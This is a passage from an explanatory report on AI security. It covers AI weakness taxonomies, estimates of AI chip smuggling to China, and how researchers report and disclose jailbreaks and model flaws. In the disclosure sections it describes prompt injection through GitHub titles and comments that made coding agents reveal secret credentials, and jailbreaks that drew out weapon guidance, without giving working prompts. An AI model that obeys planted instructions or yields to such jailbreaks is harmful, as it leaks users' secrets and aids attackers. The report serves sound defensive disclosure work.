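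The two RAND totals, 38 and 31, count different things. The 2024 list covers ways to steal model weights, including bribery, and RAND does not claim it is complete. The 2026 scheme covers flaws in AI systems themselves, most of which have little in common with ordinary programming errors.

Alhajjar and colleagues found that developers can only partly repair many of these weaknesses. If a program fails to check a password, a programmer can correct the line responsible, but a model's tendency to follow planted text comes from how it learned, so there is no single line to correct and a new version may behave the same way. The researchers recommend limiting what the system can do, monitoring it and checking where its data came from. For the email assistant, this could mean requiring the user's approval before it forwards a file.

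They rated weaknesses in training data as the greatest overall risk. The poisoning experiments make this plausible, though none of them involved a current frontier model. An engineer can use a classification of weaknesses to see where to look, but she also needs a threat model to decide what to fix first, because a serious weakness that no attacker can reach may matter less than a minor one on a public website.

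### How many AI chips were smuggled to China?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

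They modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large numbers of chips and send some of them on to China.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sellers | 38 | 150 | 4 |
| Chips sold by each per month | 17 | 1,000 | 59 |
| Cloud companies involved | 1 | 10 | 10 |
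| Chips bought by each per year | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share sent to China | 40% | 99% | 2.5 |

A Monte Carlo simulation drew random values for these inputs many times and calculated a total each time. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that the small sellers were the only route smugglers used on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole model was wrong.

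A pocket calculator gets close to their answer. The middle of a range this wide is best measured by multiplying its ends and taking the square root, which gives about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month:

75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

The second route and the allowance for error account for the rest. Most of the estimate therefore comes from two numbers, and the number of chips per seller is by far the less certain of the two.

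The evidence for the number of sellers is fairly good. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips online and verified 25. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number when they searched Chinese marketplaces. If only the 25 verified sellers were real, the same calculation would give 39,000 chips, though other sellers may not advertise.

Sales per seller are much harder to establish, and the figure chosen matters more than everything else in the model. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist used 200 as the bottom of their range because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. One order of 2,400 equals a year's sales for 12 average sellers, so a few large dealers could raise the total a great deal.

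The known cases are a small part of the estimated total. Three cases in the paper were worth $120 million, $103 million and $390 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the first case, they come to about 12,000 chips, even if every suspected shipment reached China. The other 128,000 or so chips in the median estimate are an extrapolation. Smugglers hide their shipments, so a large undetected share is quite plausible, but nobody has measured it.

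Other errors could make the result too high or too low. A chip that passes through two sellers might be counted twice. Some advertised chips may be fake, and the largest deals probably never appear online. The researchers also admit they focused on how smuggling could succeed, which may make it look easier than it is.

They are open about most of this and published the model online so that readers can change the inputs, but their wording is sometimes too strong. They write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, while their method supports only "more likely than not". Their claim that smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024 calls for even more caution, since its range is 1% to 40% and it also depends on estimates of Huawei's production.

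In October 2023, the same researchers had forecast that thousands to tens of thousands of chips would be smuggled each year if Chinese buyers made a serious effort, with an even chance of more than 12,500 in 2024 (CNAS, 2023). The later median of 140,000 is 11 times as high. Epoch AI considers that later press reports bore out the expectation of larger-scale smuggling. That supports the direction of the forecast, but not a total of 140,000.

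### How a reader can check

Some of RAND's evidence comes from people it cannot name, and its acknowledgements list 18 experts without linking them to particular claims. Readers can look for public evidence for each important claim, which is fairly easy because RAND's appendix gives real examples for most attack routes. Claims that rest only on private testimony deserve less confidence, however senior the source.

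Agreement between reports is also weaker evidence than it seems if the same people worked on them. Nevo wrote or co-wrote four of the documents discussed here. Nichols and Greaves, who wrote with him about AI agents, are among the experts RAND thanked in 2024. Reports that rely on the same news outlet have a similar problem. Allen's written testimony on chip smuggling to a House of Representatives committee drew on The Information, as did Grunewald and Fist, so it is not fully independent support for their figure.

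With a small panel, the number of people behind each score matters more than the size of the whole study. Most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of the attack routes. Suppose four people rate a route for criminal gangs, and three give it a 1 while the fourth gives it a 2. The average rounds to 1, which moves the defence from SL3 to SL4. If only the fourth person had investigated such gangs, the average hides the best evidence. Readers can check for this by looking at the spread of opinions and recalculating close results with one answer changed. The size of RAND's panel is also unclear, since the report's conclusion mentions 31 interviews and its methods chapter mentions 32.

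National security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. If so, a study of known incidents will underestimate the danger, and people without access to classified information can't tell by how much. Officials may also have reasons to stress a threat. For example, RAND cites a figure of more than 175,000 Chinese hackers, which is implied by the FBI director's testimony to a committee that helps set the bureau's budget. The figure may be right, but readers should note who gave it and to whom, and check whether the conclusion holds without it.

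Funders and authors can also gain from a recommendation. RAND's 2024 report credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point readers to a full list of donors. SL3 calls for well-funded testing by an elite outside team. Irregular sells this service, and its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The advice is still sensible, and many security experts with nothing to sell would give it. *AI Security Priorities* raised a similar question about its authors' companies.

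Open Philanthropy paid for the chip-smuggling paper, which recommends technology that verifies where a chip is. Grunewald works for IAPS, an early promoter of that technology. These interests are more intellectual than financial, but they are a reason to see what researchers with other views conclude. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also finds that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, but it puts more emphasis on certifying distributors and approving shipping companies.

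### What agencies and developers know

A state agency can learn about threats from intercepted messages, informants and undisclosed break-ins. It may know that a particular foreign intelligence service has already tried to recruit an AI company's staff, which would be more useful than any number of expert scores. But it can rarely publish the evidence, and it may tell only that company.

A developer knows much more about its own defences than about attacks on other companies or attacks that left no trace in its logs. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company should cut the number of people who can access its model weights to the low tens. A security manager could quickly count those people and check the logs for unusual copying. Anthropic publishes risk reports but redacts sensitive details.

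Even chip companies and the US government have limited information about smuggled chips. The companies sell through layers of distributors and often don't know where their products end up. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China. A rough public estimate is therefore useful, mainly as a reason to collect better data. If chips could report their location, the companies could replace much of the guesswork with a count.

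RAND's security levels would be easier to test. A developer that claimed SL3 could invite ten professionals to spend several months and $1 million trying to reach its model weights, then let an outside group publish the result without the technical details. One successful attack would disprove the claim, but a few failed attacks would be only weak evidence for it. If three companies ran the test and every attack failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 63%.

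## Reporting flaws and publishing results

A researcher who finds a flaw in a commercial model usually can't repair it, because only the developer can retrain the model or change its filters. She has to give the company enough detail to fix the flaw without revealing enough for attackers to exploit it. The usual order is to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, find out which other vendors' models have it, report it, agree on how long the developer has to fix it, decide what to withhold, and publish.

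### From a finding to a report

The team confirms a flaw by reproducing it. Ideally, a colleague does this from a fresh account, using only the written instructions. Vendors need those instructions too, and Anthropic pays no bounty for a report that lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem. The report should also give the success rate and the result of the control, such as 31 of 50 attempts with the trick and none of 50 without it.

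*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers also need to know which version of the model the researcher tested, how she reached it (through a website, an API or another company's product) and where she was, since local laws differ. Most reporting forms ask for only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

Severity depends on what an attacker gains. A jailbreak that reliably produces advice found in any library is minor, while one that occasionally produces working malware may be serious. The team should then try the same attack on other vendors' models, because flaws often carry over.

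Evidence of a flaw can itself be dangerous. If a model has given instructions for a weapon, the team should black out the details in its screenshots. If the flaw involves sexual images of children, the team must not save or send them, because even possessing them may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting forms warn people about this.

### How disclosure works for software

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected vendors first and publish after an agreed time. It began as a compromise between researchers who wanted to publish at once and companies that preferred to keep flaws secret. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. It accepts a report, contacts the vendors, helps to settle how long everyone will keep the flaw confidential, and then publishes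 an advisory, so no single vendor can suppress the finding.

Software security also has a shared catalogue of known flaws, called CVE, and a common severity score, CVSS. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure made companies release fixes much faster. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

All this suits a flaw that can be fully fixed. If version 2.0 of an image viewer fails to check a file's length, a programmer adds the check and releases version 2.1. Users can look up which version they have, and the researcher can publish the details once most of them have updated.

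### Why model flaws fit badly

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has tried the same process on jailbreaks. In early 2025 two people reported jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many chatbots, according to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One affected eight companies' services and the other seven. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the five had 50 days to respond and X had 17.

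The published note describes the two techniques in general terms and omits the exact prompts. It states that various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but its vendor entries contain only one statement, in which DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by a jailbreak that the same note lists as affecting it. Six other companies have the status "unknown", and Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is listed as affected by both techniques. The note therefore doesn't show which companies fixed which problems.

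Some of the confusion arises because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a model has no clear line between a broken and an unbroken state. If a new filter cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%, a vendor who calls the flaw fixed and a researcher who says the jailbreak still works are both right.

Vendors also disagree about severity, as they did over a flaw in three companies' coding agents. Security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers planted instructions in titles and comments on GitHub, and agents that read them revealed secret credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported the vendors' responses in April 2026. The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

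| Vendor | Date of report | Vendor's response | Reward | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | Rated it critical | $100 | Blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | Confirmed it | $1,337 | Added protective text to the agent's instructions |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 | Released a fix in March |

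The company that rated the flaw most severe paid the least. According to Guan, Anthropic's change stopped his particular attack, but a reworded one should still work, though he didn't fully test this. Google's agent kept the same tools. Neither change fixed the underlying problem, which is that these agents read strangers' text with access to both powerful tools and secret keys.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. These policies treated unauthorised access to data as eligible in all nine mentions, prompt injection in ten of 14, and jailbreaks in three of 11.

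Google's policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that a complete repair may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the usual worry is that one customer might harm another. It is much weaker when a user wants help with a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

### The proposals of March 2025

In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a new system for reporting AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel, who co-wrote the paper, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer, which leaves others exposed.

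Under one proposal, researchers would fill out a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it breaks, and states how often the bad output appears. Developers would offer safe harbour to good-faith researchers, accept anonymous reports, and extend their bounties beyond security to cover safety and trustworthiness. A researcher who found that a chatbot gives dangerous mental-health advice could then report it in the same way as a data leak.

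The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The center would also set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also urges governments, when buying AI systems, to favour those that outsiders have tested.

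The centre would save researchers a lot of work, but it couldn't force a developer to fix a flaw. Its main power would be the threat of publication, which is weak if the flaw is too dangerous to describe publicly. The paper's contributors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. They know how reporting works in practice, but HackerOne and Bugcrowd would also profit from more bounty programmes.

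### Who accepted jailbreak reports in 2026

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest account of the situation last August. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The year-round paid programmes they want would benefit people like them, but they also know the process first-hand because both find and report jailbreaks.

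Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. For jailbreaks that produce help with biological and similar weapons, the main reporting route at OpenAI and Anthropic was a bounty programme that researchers had to apply to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone who was rejected, or who refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, had no safe way to report such a jailbreak directly to a developer.

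Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The page doesn't list joining the bounty programme as a requirement, and it includes no promise of a reply, a reward or a date for a fix. CERT/CC is another possible route, as the 2025 cases show, though CERT/CC may not get an answer either.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the company's address for safety problems. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of a single report. xAI may have repaired the flaw without telling him, in which case he couldn't know when it was safe to publish.

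Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also result from having too few staff to answer reports.

Google told researchers in October 2025 that a bounty programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants people to report these issues through the buttons inside its products, because those reports can include the model and the context. It has also said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

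Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons, one of which let them mark an answer as unsafe but gave no receipt and no way to explain the method behind it. Google's reasoning may justify not paying for every jailbreak, since a company could spend a lot on small variations of the same trick, but it doesn't justify having no inbox where a specialist can describe a serious one and get a reply.

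### Confidentiality and grading

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The confidentiality agreement also covers the test questions, the safeguards and the models. OpenAI's equivalent agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

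These terms can leave other companies exposed. Anthropic asks researchers to report an ordinary security flaw separately to every organisation it affects. But a participant in its biological programme who finds that a jailbreak also works on Gemini would apparently need Anthropic's consent before telling Google. This is backwards, because reports of the more dangerous flaws would take longer to reach other companies.

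Some secrecy is necessary, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements that cover the full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could tell governments and other affected vendors at once, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. This would address the safety concern without hiding how often a company's safeguards fail.

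Until then, a group should read the agreement before it submits anything. A group that mainly wants the flaw repaired may reasonably sign and take the money, but a doctoral student who needs to publish the work probably shouldn't sign.

The developer also decides how serious a submission is. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, while researchers who want a reward have a reason to exaggerate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a public rubric, with appeals to an independent expert. Although Gleave has many contacts at the developers, he and Barton-Cooper report that companies still contest FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

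Developers can share what they learn with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under its information-sharing agreement, a member could warn competitors faster than an outsider could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

### Anthropic's open scheme and severity scale

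Anthropic has a much more open scheme, but only for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It launched the scheme after the government suspended the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak. Anyone can report a way of getting past the model's cyber safeguards, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other vendors. Anthropic does not pay for reports.

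Barton-Cooper and Gleave think political pressure explains why cyber reports get better terms than biological ones. The timing supports this explanation, though biological jailbreaks may also be harder to discuss safely.

In early July, Anthropic also published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The company is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

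- *Capability gain:* how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- *Breadth:* on how many kinds of target or task does it work?
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- *Discoverability:* how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

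The total of the four scores sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. This limits a company's ability to play down a report, though the company can still give low scores.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible, but it also suits Anthropic, because the jailbreak behind the June suspension, as the company describes it, would probably score near the bottom of the scale. Oddly, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets full marks. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to act, but it would be a poor basis for paying rewards, because the researcher who kept quiet would earn less.

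There is little evidence that anyone uses the scale. Anthropic's draft contains hypothetical and historical examples, but no scores for reported jailbreaks. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work. A good test would be for Anthropic and two outside experts to score the same 20 reports separately and publish how often they agreed.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which launched on 1 July 2026, is a free tool for sending one report to many organisations. It developed from the March 2025 proposals. The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form run by MITRE, an American research organisation. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

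The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report that other software can read, and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should get it. The researcher chooses the final recipients, or downloads the report and sends it herself.

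By default the tool stores no reports, so it doesn't create a central collection of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. But a researcher can't use it to find out whether anyone acted on her report, and she still has to negotiate a publication date with each vendor.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the launch version of FLARE-AI as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. These tests are evidence that people can use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on the number of reports and the speed of repairs to future research. For now, a team should use FLARE-AI to prepare its report but also contact each vendor directly.

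### Deciding what to publish

Full publication lets other researchers check a result and lets companies that the team overlooked test their own products. It also gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly. Withholding details gives vendors time to make repairs, but readers then have to trust the team's claims, and a vendor can more easily dismiss those claims.

Details of a software flaw usually become safer to publish over time, because most people eventually install the repaired version. That may never happen with a jailbreak, because a filter can block the original wording but miss a variation, and nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. Waiting times before publication vary widely. 0DIN (2025), a reporting programme founded by Mozilla, published a record of one jailbreak in DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI models about eight months after disclosing it to vendors, compared with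 50 days or less for CERT/CC.

A team can decide separately whether to publish each part of its evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) sets out two tiers of disclosure. The public gets the test procedure, the scoring rules, summary results and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. Affected vendors and peer reviewers get the full transcripts in confidence.

The paper also suggests a cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the sealed data. Changing even one character of the data would change the fingerprint, so an auditor who later receives the data can confirm that nobody has altered it since the team issued the fingerprint. The fingerprint can't show whether the original experiment was sound.

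Success rates, test dates, model versions and vendors' responses help readers a great deal and attackers very little, so a team should nearly always publish them. It should almost never publish instructions for causing serious harm that a model produced, since the paper's argument doesn't depend on them. Deciding how much of the method to publish is harder. A general description helps other developers look for the flaw, while a ready-made prompt mostly saves an attacker time. If the prompt is already circulating on social media, withholding it protects less, but a paper that confirms which models the prompt works on could still help an attacker choose one.

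Sometimes a method is safer to publish than its result. Researchers who found the hidden widths of OpenAI models, for example, published their method but kept two of the widths secret.

### A flaw in three vendors' models

Suppose a university laboratory finds a way of phrasing requests that makes a chatbot help with phishing and simple malware. The students write 50 harmful requests and send each one ten times to several chatbots, with and without the trick. Two people check the answers by hand. The trick works 62% of the time on vendor A's model, 48% on B's and 71% on C's, compared with a success rate of about 2% without it.

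| Date in 2027 | What the team does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 11–22 January | Confirms the flaw and looks for other affected vendors | Nothing |
| 26 January | Reports to A, B, C and CERT/CC, proposing to publish on 26 April | A fingerprint of the sealed data |
| 9 February | Answers A's questions, refuses B's confidentiality agreement, and asks CERT/CC to find a contact at C | Nothing |
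| 16 March | Retests A's model after a repair | Nothing |
| 26 April | Grants B 30 more days | A notice that three unnamed chatbots share a flaw and one vendor has acted |
| 26 May | Retests all three models | The paper, with vendors' names, dates, success rates and a general account of the method |
| 26 November | Tests the latest versions | The prompts, if they no longer work on any of the three |

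The team reports the flaw to vendors A, B and C on the same day because a repair by A could reveal it to people who would then try it on B and C. The team refuses to sign B's agreement, which would bar it from publishing and perhaps from talking to the other vendors. B still has the full report and can repair the flaw without paying the team.

On 16 March the original prompts work only 4% of the time on A's model. The students then reword the trick in ten ways, and the success rate rises to 19%. They send the new examples to A and plan to publish both figures, because the 4% figure alone would make the repair look more effective than it is.

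In April, B asks for more time and gives a date for its new filter, so an extension is reasonable. The team grants only one extension. It postpones the whole paper because a description of A's flaw would also describe B's. By 26 May, B's rate has fallen to 6%. C has sent only an automated reply, and its rate is still 70%.

Naming C could attract attackers, but C has had 120 days, and its business customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. The paper leaves out the wording of the trick, so an attacker would still have to work it out. If the flaw gave real help with biological weapons, the team should withhold even the general method and take the evidence to a government agency such as AISI or CAISI as soon as C failed to respond.

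In November the students run the prompts again. If the prompts still work on C's model, they stay sealed, and other researchers who want to check the paper can ask for them under the same confidentiality terms as the peer reviewers.
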